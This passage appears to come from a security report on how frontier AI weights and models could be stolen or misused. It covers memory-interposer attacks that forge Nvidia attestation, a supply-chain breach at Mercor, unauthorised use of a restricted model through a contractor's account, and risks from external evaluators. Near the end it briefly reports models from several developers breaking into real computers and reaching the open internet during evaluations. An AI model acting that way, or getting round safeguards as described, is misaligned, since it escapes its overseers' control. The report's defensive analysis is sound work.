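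Outsiders can check only part of Nvidia's confidential computing system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) relies on scattered documents, experiments and, in places, informed speculation to explain how it works. The design may be sound, but fewer independent experts have been able to test it than could have if Nvidia had published it in full.

It is also unclear how much frontier developers use confidential computing. In 2025, Anthropic said it was still "researching and building" the technology and named weight security as one of two reasons to adopt it. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 noted in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs did not yet support it. If that is still true, Anthropic cannot protect its models this way on all four of the chip families it uses, and a thief would look for a copy on the TPUs.

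### Three attacks on protected memory

A server's main memory sits on removable modules next to the processor. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts data before sending it to these modules, so someone who only reads a module should learn nothing useful. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on this protection, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

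The attacks target Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Server memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
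| Access needed | Physical access to the server | Limited physical access to the main board | Physical access and control of the operating system's core |
| What the researchers obtained | An Intel attestation key | Ability to read and change SGX-protected memory | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD-protected virtual machine |
| Effect on accelerators | None reported | None reported | Passed Nvidia's attestation without running the work in protected mode |
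| Chip makers' reply | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that they built the device from second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that they extracted the key within 45 minutes. The device only observed memory traffic.

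Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham, used a device that interfered with the traffic so that two memory addresses led to the same physical location. Intel acknowledged that this let the researchers freely read and write SGX-protected memory. The same team had broken AMD's protection in 2024 with the BadRAM attack. Intel and AMD fixed that problem in software, but KU Leuven said the new attack showed that the underlying hardware was still exposed.

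WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4 memory. The WireTap group then extended its method to DDR5, which newer servers use. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon servers and AMD's Zen 5 processors, and concluded that their results affect nearly every server enclave on the market. Intel's response, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon chips and its Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned.

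Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and simple soldering tools. States could already afford the equipment, but now a single technician could buy it with a month's wages. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the researchers have published the schematics, so an attacker needs less skill than they did, though still a considerable amount.

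### Why the chip makers have not fixed it

All three attacks exploit deterministic encryption, in which identical data at the same memory address always produces identical ciphertext (encrypted data) under the same key. An observer cannot read the ciphertext but can see when a value repeats and sometimes work out what it is. This works best on data with few possible values, such as the intermediate results of some cryptographic calculations.

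Nvidia's white paper describes the same weakness and calls it "unacceptable" on the connection between the processor and the GPU. Nvidia avoids it there by changing one of the inputs to the encryption with every message, so that identical messages look different once encrypted. One of the white paper's goals is to prevent interposers on this connection and on main memory from leaking data. For main memory, however, Nvidia depends on Intel and AMD processors, which encrypt deterministically. Chuang and colleagues did not have to break Nvidia's own encryption, because Nvidia relies on this weaker memory encryption.

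Unlike the server version, an older version of Intel's SGX, made for personal computers, varied the encryption with each write. But it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version protects up to a terabyte. Intel has discontinued the older version, partly because it was slow, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences against these attacks. Fixing the server version requires new hardware inside the processor. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in current processors through a software update, so servers already in data centres will stay vulnerable until they are replaced.

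Intel and AMD both say, as they did before the attacks, that their products are not meant to prevent attacks that require physical access. But many customers buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the machine's operator, who has physical access. Chuang and colleagues tell users to "ensure they trust their cloud". For a developer worried about its host, that advice removes much of the reason to use the technology.

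Nvidia's position is less clear. In its white paper, last revised two months before TEE.fail became public, Nvidia promises protection against "basic physical attacks" but excludes "sophisticated" ones. It gives interposers as its example of a basic attack. A $1,000 interposer seems to qualify, although the complete attack also requires control of the operating system and a good knowledge of cryptography.

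### What TEE.fail did to Nvidia's attestation

Chuang and colleagues extracted the Intel key used to attest the main processor. With this key, they could sign false reports for any machine, and the reports would show an up-to-date Intel enclave. They could also present the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as coming from their own. They did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip or read weights from a GPU's memory.

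The researchers tested this on software from Phala Network, a company that helps customers run programs in enclaves. Two applications, including a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection. A customer would have seen valid evidence of a protected GPU and might have sent its secrets to an unprotected machine.

The most serious consequence for a developer would come at the fourth step of confidential computing, where a key system that accepted a false report could release the key for the weights to an attacker's machine. The researchers did not try this with a frontier developer's key system, and it would not always work, for example if the system accepted requests only from a list of known processors in known buildings. Several blockchain projects began adopting such checks after the disclosure.

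Confidential computing also changes what a thief needs to take out of the building. Over a connection limited to one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to send, but a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a millisecond. An egress limit therefore does little to stop the theft of a key. A remote attacker would still need to copy the encrypted weights, but a host already has them in its storage.

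### Attacks that need no physical access

Chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks is understandable, because an attacker with physical access can do a lot of harm to any computer. Researchers have also found flaws in enclaves that an attacker could exploit through software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the root seed of AMD's Milan server processors, the secret from which each chip derives the keys for its attestation reports. Milan dates from 2021, so the attack may not work on AMD's newer chips. The paper also cites Fabricked and StackWarp, two other 2026 attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP.

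Checks on the chip's own code can fail too. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD had used an insecure method to verify microcode, the lowest level of a processor's instructions, and that an attacker could load a malicious version. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists this flaw in a timeline with HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by analysing patterns in encrypted memory. HyperTheft is more relevant here than most of this research because it targeted a model, but it is still a laboratory result and doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct a model with a trillion weights in the same way.

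A host can respond to software flaws more easily than to a weakness in the memory hardware. The chip maker issues an update, the host installs it, and the developer uses attestation to confirm that the machine runs the new version. That check works only if the attestation keys are still secret. An attacker who has the root seed could make an outdated machine appear up to date.

### Flaws in server management and container software

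Attackers have already used a serious flaw in remote-management controllers. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software that AMI supplies to several server makers. The flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10, let anyone who could reach a controller over a network take it over without a password. AMI issued a fix, but each server maker had to adapt it and each operator had to install it. In June 2025, the cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The listing did not link it to any theft of model weights.

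Nvidia's container software has had flaws that could expose one customer's data to another. A container is a package for running a program on a machine that other customers may share, and Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives such programs access to the GPU. The cloud security company Wiz disclosed one flaw in September 2024 and another in July 2025, each of which allowed a malicious container to take control of the whole machine. Both were rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Nvidia fixed them, although its first repair of the 2024 flaw was incomplete. Wiz presented both as research findings, not as attacks it had seen.

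These flaws are most dangerous on machines that do not use confidential computing. An attacker who controls the server's operating system can usually read the memory of everything that runs on it, including the weights in use. A working enclave should keep the weights secret even from this attacker. Developers that rent whole servers are also less exposed to the container flaws, because no other customer runs programs on the same machine. They are still exposed to a flawed controller, which an attacker can exploit regardless of how many customers share the server.

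### From the laboratory to a data centre

TEE.fail requires both physical access to a server's memory slots and control of its operating system, and different people often hold these. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that describes the attack as taking three minutes but adds that the attacker must first compromise the core of the operating system. A repair technician may lack control of the software, while a remote hacker cannot reach the memory slots. The hosting company has both kinds of access, and so might a foreign intelligence service that had recruited a technician and broken into the host's network. If the developer controls the operating system on a dedicated server, the host would also have to compromise that system.

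An attacker who wants the weights themselves would find GPU memory harder to reach than the main memory in these experiments. It is in the same package as the GPU's processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. None of the three attacks targeted it. But the weights there are unencrypted, so anyone who found a way to read the memory could read them directly.

Successful attacks could be difficult to notice afterwards. The Intel machine in Chuang and colleagues' attack still had fully trusted status when they took its key, so attestation did not reveal the device attached to its memory. After extracting the key, a technician could remove the interposer and sign false reports elsewhere. The developer's best evidence might be in its key system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key and, for particularly dangerous models, keeping the key system offline except when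 a server needs it. An unexpected request would then stand out, but an attacker who took the key directly from a legitimate server's memory would not need to make one.

The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. Attackers may also have easier options, especially if most frontier weights still run on machines without enclaves, where stealing them doesn't require an interposer.

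Laboratory attacks provide less evidence about the hardware vendors, because the researchers acted as dishonest operators of genuine equipment and did not test what a dishonest chip maker could do. A vendor that kept copies of its chips' private keys could sign false attestations without touching a server. The developer could not detect this through attestation, because the false reports would carry genuine signatures. Nothing in this research suggests that Intel, AMD or Nvidia has done this, and a company caught doing it would lose customers far beyond the AI industry.

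## What incident reports show about data-labelling firms and other contractors

Incident reports show what attackers have done outside the laboratory, though only in cases that became public. In several cases from 2025 and 2026 involving data-labelling firms and other contractors of AI developers, outsiders obtained training documents, personal records and the use of an unreleased model. There is no public report of anyone stealing weights this way.

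### What labelling firms do and what they receive

A model that has only learned to predict text is bad at following instructions. Developers improve it with examples and ratings from people, and they buy much of this work from data-labelling firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor.

In a typical task, a worker logs in to the firm's website, reads a prompt and two answers from a model, and marks the better answer under the developer's grading rules. Specialists such as doctors may instead write difficult questions with marking schemes, which the developer uses to score the model's attempts during further training. If a task needs live answers, the website sends the worker's message to the developer's servers and displays the reply. This gives the worker black-box access, sometimes to an unreleased model. The work does not require a copy of the weights, which normally stay on the machines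 of the developer or its cloud host.

Some contractors use models with fewer safeguards than the public versions. According to The Next Web's article on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, 133 million contractor chats ran without bioweapon filters.

Labelling firms have few employees and many freelancers. Scale AI had about 1,400 employees when it cut some 200 jobs in July 2025, and far more freelancers, who did the labelling. Mercor said in October 2025 that more than 30,000 experts worked through its platform. A developer could hardly vet so many people as carefully as its own staff. According to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, Mercor does not tell its workers whose model they are training. This limits what one dishonest worker can sell, but an intruder in Mercor's systems could probably match projects to customers.

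| What the firm may hold | How a thief could use it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and model answers | To see which skills a developer is working on |
| Grading rules | To copy the behaviour that a developer rewards |
| Project names and schedules | To learn about unreleased models and guess where they are |
| Log-ins to a model | To use the model until the developer closes the account |
| Workers' personal records | To choose people to bribe, threaten or impersonate |

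Short grading rules can reveal a lot. Suppose a rule gives full marks to a programming answer only if the model tested its code first. A rival who reads it learns which habit the developer rewards and can use the same rule that day.

Competing developers often use the same labelling firm, so a single breach could expose several of them. Mercor's clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

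### The breach at Mercor

The attack on Mercor began with other companies' software. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that developers use to scan their code for security flaws. This gave the group the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. TeamPCP used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages.

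One version ran its hidden code when a program loaded the library, and the other ran it whenever Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM. Both collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys and sent them to the attackers' server. The Next Web reports that the packages were available for only about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM has 97 million downloads a month.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* instead attributes the LiteLLM breach to allegedly fake security credentials from Delve, a company that helps others obtain security certificates. An unreliable certificate might explain why customers trusted LiteLLM, but it would not by itself let anyone publish a malicious package. The Trivy account explains how the attackers got in and draws on analyses by three security companies.

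Mercor confirmed the breach soon afterwards. Lapsus$, the extortion group behind the Okta breach, then said that it had Mercor's data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, describes what Mercor admitted and what the attackers claimed:

| Source | Statement |
|---|---|
| Mercor | It was "one of thousands of companies" that the LiteLLM attack affected; it had contained the incident and outside investigators were at work |
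| Lapsus$ | It had taken up to four terabytes, including source code and database records |
| Samples that Lapsus$ published | Apparent Slack messages and support tickets, and two videos of Mercor's AI systems talking with contractors |
| Unconfirmed reports online | The thieves may also have customers' datasets and details of their secret projects |

Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* reports that Mercor did not say whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' or contractors' data. Citing court filings and the hackers' own claims, The Next Web lists the data reportedly taken as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. A lawsuit against Mercor alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud.

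If these figures are right, most of the stolen data was recordings and identity documents, which have little direct value for building a model. They could still help an attacker impersonate an expert, or find one who is in financial trouble and also works for a developer.

Developers were more worried about their training methods. *Wired*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Meta had paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but continued its projects. The Next Web's account of Anthropic's response is inconsistent. Its summary says that Anthropic had started an investigation, but the article says that Anthropic had not commented publicly. Meta's pause shows that the company took the risk seriously, but it does not prove that the thieves obtained Meta's methods.

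The four terabytes allegedly stolen from Mercor are at least twice the size of a model with a trillion weights, and copying that much takes about nine hours at one gigabit per second. If the claim is true, Mercor's systems did not stop an outgoing transfer as large as a frontier model. A labelling firm that held model weights on similar systems could have them stolen within a day.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

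Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, about two weeks after the LiteLLM attack. It considered the model too dangerous for general release because of its skill at cyberattacks, so it offered access to about 40 organisations to help them fix their software first. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen.

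Many later articles repeat Bloomberg's account, so they do not independently confirm it. The main statements have different origins:

| Question | Anthropic's statements | Bloomberg's account, based on its source and documents |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use Mythos? | It was investigating a report that they had | Yes, from 7 April and regularly afterwards |
| Where did they get in? | The report concerned one of its "third-party vendor environments" | Through the system reserved for outside vendors |
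| How did they get in? | No public explanation | One member worked for a contractor; the group guessed the model's location with the help of information from the Mercor leak |
| What did they do with it? | No public explanation | Nothing related to cybersecurity |
| Did they get further? | No sign so far of a breach beyond the vendor environment | No claim that they took weights |

Anthropic gave its statement about the vendor environment to several news organisations, including Bloomberg and CBS News. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no compromise of its own systems. This early finding came a day after the story appeared, and Anthropic had an interest in describing the incident as limited. But the finding is consistent with the reported method, which involved only the interface to the model.

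The link to Mercor is less certain. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the group relied on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. Tom's Hardware describes this information as the naming formats Anthropic had used for earlier models. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that any of it came from Mercor. If it did, the case shows how leaked project details that look harmless can help someone use a model.

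The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group guessed the model's web address. A correct guess should not give access if the server also checks whether each account has permission to use that model. Either this check was missing in the vendor environment or the contractor's account had broader permission than it needed. Both would be ordinary mistakes in access control, and neither would let the group download the weights.

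Outsiders cannot easily check the group's claim that it avoided cybersecurity work. Tom's Hardware reports that the members asked for simple things, such as websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice. Anthropic could check the claim against its records of the group's requests, but it does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. An undated VKTR article said Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities.

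The group apparently used Mythos for two weeks before its access became public. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests it may have learned of the access from someone outside the company, though it could already have been investigating. Someone who uses a contractor's valid account carefully is hard to distinguish from the contractor.

Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, who estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to Mythos. He considered a leak nearly inevitable, which follows from the number of users. He also said that China must already have breached the model, but he gave no evidence and did not say whether he meant that China had used the model or had obtained its weights.

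### Other leaks from contractors and suppliers

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had exposed customers' material by keeping thousands of pages of project files in Google documents that anyone with the link could open. Some contained confidential instructions for work on Google's and Meta's models, and one xAI project included 700 conversation prompts. Other files listed workers' email addresses and pay, and strangers could edit some of the documents. Scale then stopped its users from sharing documents publicly and began an investigation.

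The discovery came soon after Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of Scale for about $14.3 billion. The deal made Meta the largest outside owner of a contractor that worked for its competitors Google and OpenAI, which both moved to reduce their work with Scale.

In July 2025, Business Insider reported on a similar document at Surge AI, a spreadsheet of more than 120 websites that workers could use when improving Anthropic's models, and others that they should avoid. Surge had left it open to anyone with the link. Anthropic said that Surge had created the list without its knowledge. The leak revealed part of how a contractor selected training material and showed that a developer may not know which sensitive documents its contractors hold.

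Contractors outside data labelling hold other kinds of information. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to track how people used its API website. In November 2025, an attacker copied data from Mixpanel that included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers. OpenAI said the data contained no chats, passwords or API keys, and it stopped using Mixpanel. The stolen email addresses could help someone send convincing fake messages to OpenAI's customers, but Mixpanel had no access to model weights.

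In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents took less than 12 hours, after human researchers had tried for several days and failed, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached its source code or weights. It also said its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day.

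Both companies have reasons to shape the story, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity and benefits from the publicity of an alarming report, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, an experienced security chief who reviewed the findings for the *Washington Post*, thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. Some of the Slack messages concerned Anthropic's most advanced models, so access to office software can expose know-how even if the weights are well protected.

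Infobae also describes an intrusion at OpenAI in July 2026. Three researchers from Hacktron AI started with a malicious image in OpenAI's public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They spent less than $3,000 on AI services, and OpenAI paid them a reward of $6,500. Although no labelling firm was involved, the case shows that an attacker can move from a minor system to a sensitive one.

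A labelling firm can also pass on know-how by selling it. The founders of two rival firms, Scale AI and Micro1, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive denied that the company was helping to copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both accusers would gain if Mercor lost customers. But experts who write questions for one developer can write similar ones for another, and it is hard to separate their own skill from the first developer's secrets.

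### What breach statistics measure

Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that a third party was involved in 30 per cent of breaches, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. The sample was 12,195 breaches in 139 countries, mostly from November 2023 to October 2024. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone is confirmed to have obtained data without permission.

Verizon defines third-party involvement broadly, including breaches in which attackers enter through a supplier, steal data that a supplier stores, or exploit a flaw in a supplier's software. The Mercor breach would fit this definition because of LiteLLM, and so would the Mixpanel theft. The 30 per cent figure could also include breaches at companies that failed to update software from a reliable supplier.

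*M-Trends 2025* covers attacks investigated in 2024 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, and reports how the attackers first got in. Among cases where Mandiant could identify the method, the most common were exploiting software flaws (33 per cent) and using stolen credentials (16 per cent). Either method can involve a supplier, so these percentages cannot be added to Verizon's or used to check them.

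Verizon's figure is the share of breaches that involve a supplier, not the share of suppliers that have a breach. It can also rise without any increase in attacks through suppliers. Suppose 30 of the 100 breaches in a year involve a supplier. If the other 70 fall to 35 the next year and the 30 stay the same, the supplier share rises from 30 to 46 per cent.

The statistics are also very weak evidence about weight theft. Verizon's sample covers many industries, and only a handful of companies have frontier weights. A stolen customer list and a stolen frontier model would each count as one breach. A developer can conclude from the 30 per cent figure that suppliers deserve attention, but not that 30 per cent of its own risk comes from them, or that a labelling firm is more dangerous than a cloud host.

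### From a contractor's account to the weights

An attacker inside a labelling firm still has to get through several of the developer's systems to reach the weights. The table lists them in a typical order, based on the controls that RAND recommends and Anthropic has described. The last column gives publicly known cases in which someone reached each system, though Cathedral and Hacktron did not start from a labelling firm.

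| System reached | What the attacker gains | What should prevent the next step | Known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling firm | Training documents and personal records; perhaps log-ins | Narrow permissions for the firm's accounts | Mercor |
| Developer's interface for vendors | Answers from a model | An interface that returns text and gives no control of the server | Mythos |
| Developer's office software | Messages, meeting notes, staff records | Separate accounts and approved devices for research systems | Cathedral |
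| Code and research systems | Source code; possibly the location of the weights | A second employee's approval for access to weights | Hacktron, for source code |
| Storage or machines that hold weights | Encrypted weights, or readable ones in memory | Control of the keys; limits on outgoing data | None |

The number of barriers matters less if one stolen account opens several of them. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of breaking into a contractor in a given year, and each of four remaining barriers stops nine attempts in ten. If the barriers are independent, the attacker's chance of obtaining the weights is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.005 per cent. If a stolen administrator account opens three of the four, those three act as a single barrier, and the chance rises a hundredfold to 0.5 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why a developer needs to know which barriers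 depend on the same log-in system.

An attacker can also skip the early steps. The malicious LiteLLM versions collected credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds from any machine they were installed on. If an engineer at a developer had installed one on a computer with access to the weights, TeamPCP could have started near the bottom of the table without attacking a labelling firm. There is no public evidence that this happened, but shared software may offer a shorter path to the weights than a labelling firm's own systems.

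Some contractors also start with access closer to the weights than labellers have. A contractor who maintains servers or writes infrastructure code may need an account on research systems, and might have permission to change the access rules. In CBS News's paraphrase, Anthropic described its vendors as companies that help "develop its AI models", which could cover very different jobs. The risk depends on which systems a contractor's account can reach, so a developer would learn little about it by treating all its contractors as one group.

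### What incident reports leave out

Almost all of these cases became public because someone wanted attention or money. Lapsus$ published samples to pressure Mercor, and someone familiar with the Mythos group's access spoke to Bloomberg. Cathedral and Hacktron sell or promote security services. Reporters found the Scale and Surge documents because the firms had left them publicly accessible. A foreign intelligence service that had taken the same material would have no reason to announce it, and a buyer of stolen weights would want the developer to keep believing the weights were safe.

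Mandiant reported that in 57 per cent of its 2024 cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from someone outside the organisation. That figure excludes intrusions that nobody noticed. If someone copied a developer's weights, the developer might find out only by recognising its model in another company's product.

Even a discovered incident may stay secret. American data-breach laws mainly require companies to tell people whose personal information was exposed. Mercor's contractors could sue over their identity documents, but a leaked grading rule would not normally require a public notice. Since its listing in November 2026, Anthropic has had to report a cyber incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. OpenAI and most labelling firms are still private, and listed companies have some discretion over what is material.

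One client's disclosure of a supplier's mistake does not show how many other clients were affected. After AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computers from a faulty test environment, the evaluation firm Irregular would not say whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Developers may also have to search a lot of data to find such incidents. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to identify four evaluations in which its models reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

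The known attackers used stolen passwords, a poisoned package, a guessed address and documents without access controls, so they did not need their best methods. A developer can learn from these incidents which mistakes to fix first, but not how well its defences would hold against a state that saves undisclosed software flaws for important targets. Such a state could use a contractor to learn names and project details, then attack a cloud host or an engineer to get the weights. The public might hear about the contractor's breach but never learn of the second attack.

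## What workshops and case reports show about external evaluators

External evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and other faults, often before release. Most query the models, as data labellers do, but these models may be unfinished or lack safeguards. Since October 2026, some evaluators have also worked inside developers' offices. The best-known leak of weights through outside researchers happened in 2023, after Meta gave them the files.

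### Who tests frontier models

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now concentrates on national security. In 2025, CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and later tested the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found. In about half of its attempts, CAISI could take control of the computers the agent was using by combining these flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent. An outside evaluator can therefore improve a developer's security as well as add to its attack surface.

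Three private organisations do much of the other testing. METR measures how well AI systems complete long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Irregular tests skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI named all three, along with the British and American institutes, in its answers to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). It said outside assessors of its o3 model were "provided" with early checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) and the final candidates for release. This probably means the assessors could query the checkpoints, not that they received files. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*.

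METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Developers often hide this text from customers because a rival could train on it.

Access before release is often voluntary, so a developer can withdraw it. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report. The decision caused concern at AISI, which had worked with Anthropic before.

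### From queries to a copy of the weights

"Access to the model" can mean very different arrangements. The examples in this table come from public accounts, and the last column gives a judgement about the weights only.

| What the evaluator can do | Example | Route to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query an unreleased model | Outside testers of o3 | Only distillation, which needs many queries |
| Query a model without safeguards | The EU's code of practice allows for this | The same, but an intruder could do more harm with the model |
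| Fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's machines | Customers of GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud | None directly |
| Examine a model's internals | Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, at OpenAI | Depends on whether the tools can export what they read |
| Hold a copy of the weights | Researchers whom Meta approved in 2023 | The evaluator already has them |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts a model without refusals, the second row, as black-box access because the evaluator still only sends prompts and reads answers. The weights are no more exposed than in ordinary use. But someone who stole the evaluator's password could get the model's help with a weapon. The group that reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's account might have done this if the model had been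 less guarded.

None of the private evaluators named above is publicly known to hold a copy of a current frontier model's weights. The same is true of AISI and CAISI, though governments have more reason to keep such an arrangement secret.

### RUSI's workshops on evaluator access

The study by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert is the most detailed public attempt to list what could go wrong when outsiders test a model. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it in May 2026. It draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on separate consultations. In all, 39 experts took part, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, policy experts and staff of frontier developers.

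Google funded the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how much access evaluators receive. Evaluators also had input, since the acknowledgements include Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive. The study covers evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models, but not government regulators or law enforcement, so its ratings do not apply to a state body that can demand access by law.

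Hurel and colleagues define seven categories of security risk and treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome. In their Access-Risk Matrix, they rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. The table shows three of the matrix's eight rows as columns. A dash marks a combination they considered not applicable.

| Risk | What happens | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
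|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights or distils the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the methods to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for instance by planting a hidden trigger | – | – | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
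| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material leaks by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's log-in | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access continues after it should have ended | Medium | – | High |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Someone uses the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |

Querying gets a medium rating for model theft because the study includes distillation in that category. It gets a high rating for safety bypass because testers spend their time looking for prompts that defeat the safeguards, and anyone with an account could use a leaked list of those prompts.

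Reading internals is the only kind of access in the matrix rated high for model theft. Someone who can read all the weights may be able to copy them, and a badly configured storage folder could expose them by accident. Reading only some of the internals is less dangerous. An evaluator can learn a lot about a model's behaviour from its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt, without seeing the complete weights.

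Hurel and colleagues rate write access, the ability to change a model's internals, as the riskiest kind of access overall because it lets an attacker sabotage the model. An evaluator who can alter safety controls could weaken them for every later user if the changes reached the public version. But write access gets only a medium rating for theft, since a thief just needs to read the weights. The overall ranking would therefore mislead a developer mainly concerned with weight theft.

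### How much weight the ratings can bear

The ratings describe how much each kind of access contributes to an attack and are not probabilities. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access clearly helps but is not the main mechanism, and "low" that it contributes indirectly. Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on research, published incidents and what the experts told them. They call the ratings indicative and expect users to change them to fit the circumstances.

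Several of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the study's real examples do not involve evaluations. For model theft, it cites OpenAI's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models. For access persistence, it cites Surge AI's unprotected spreadsheet, although that case involved no expired account. Only Meta's LLaMA leak, the example for accidental exposure, involved a developer that had deliberately given outside researchers a model.

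The rows also combine arrangements that differ greatly in risk. "Reading internals" covers both an evaluator who sees selected activations through a developer's interface and one who has the complete weights. The high rating for theft fits the second evaluator much better than the first. The matrix does not distinguish between work on the developer's premises and work on the evaluator's own servers, a difference that may affect the risk of theft more than the depth of the test does.

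Nobody has published how many evaluators have had each kind of access and how many of them leaked something. The matrix can help a developer list precautions for a particular test, but without those counts it cannot show whether evaluators leak more than contractors or cloud hosts do.

### What shallow access can miss

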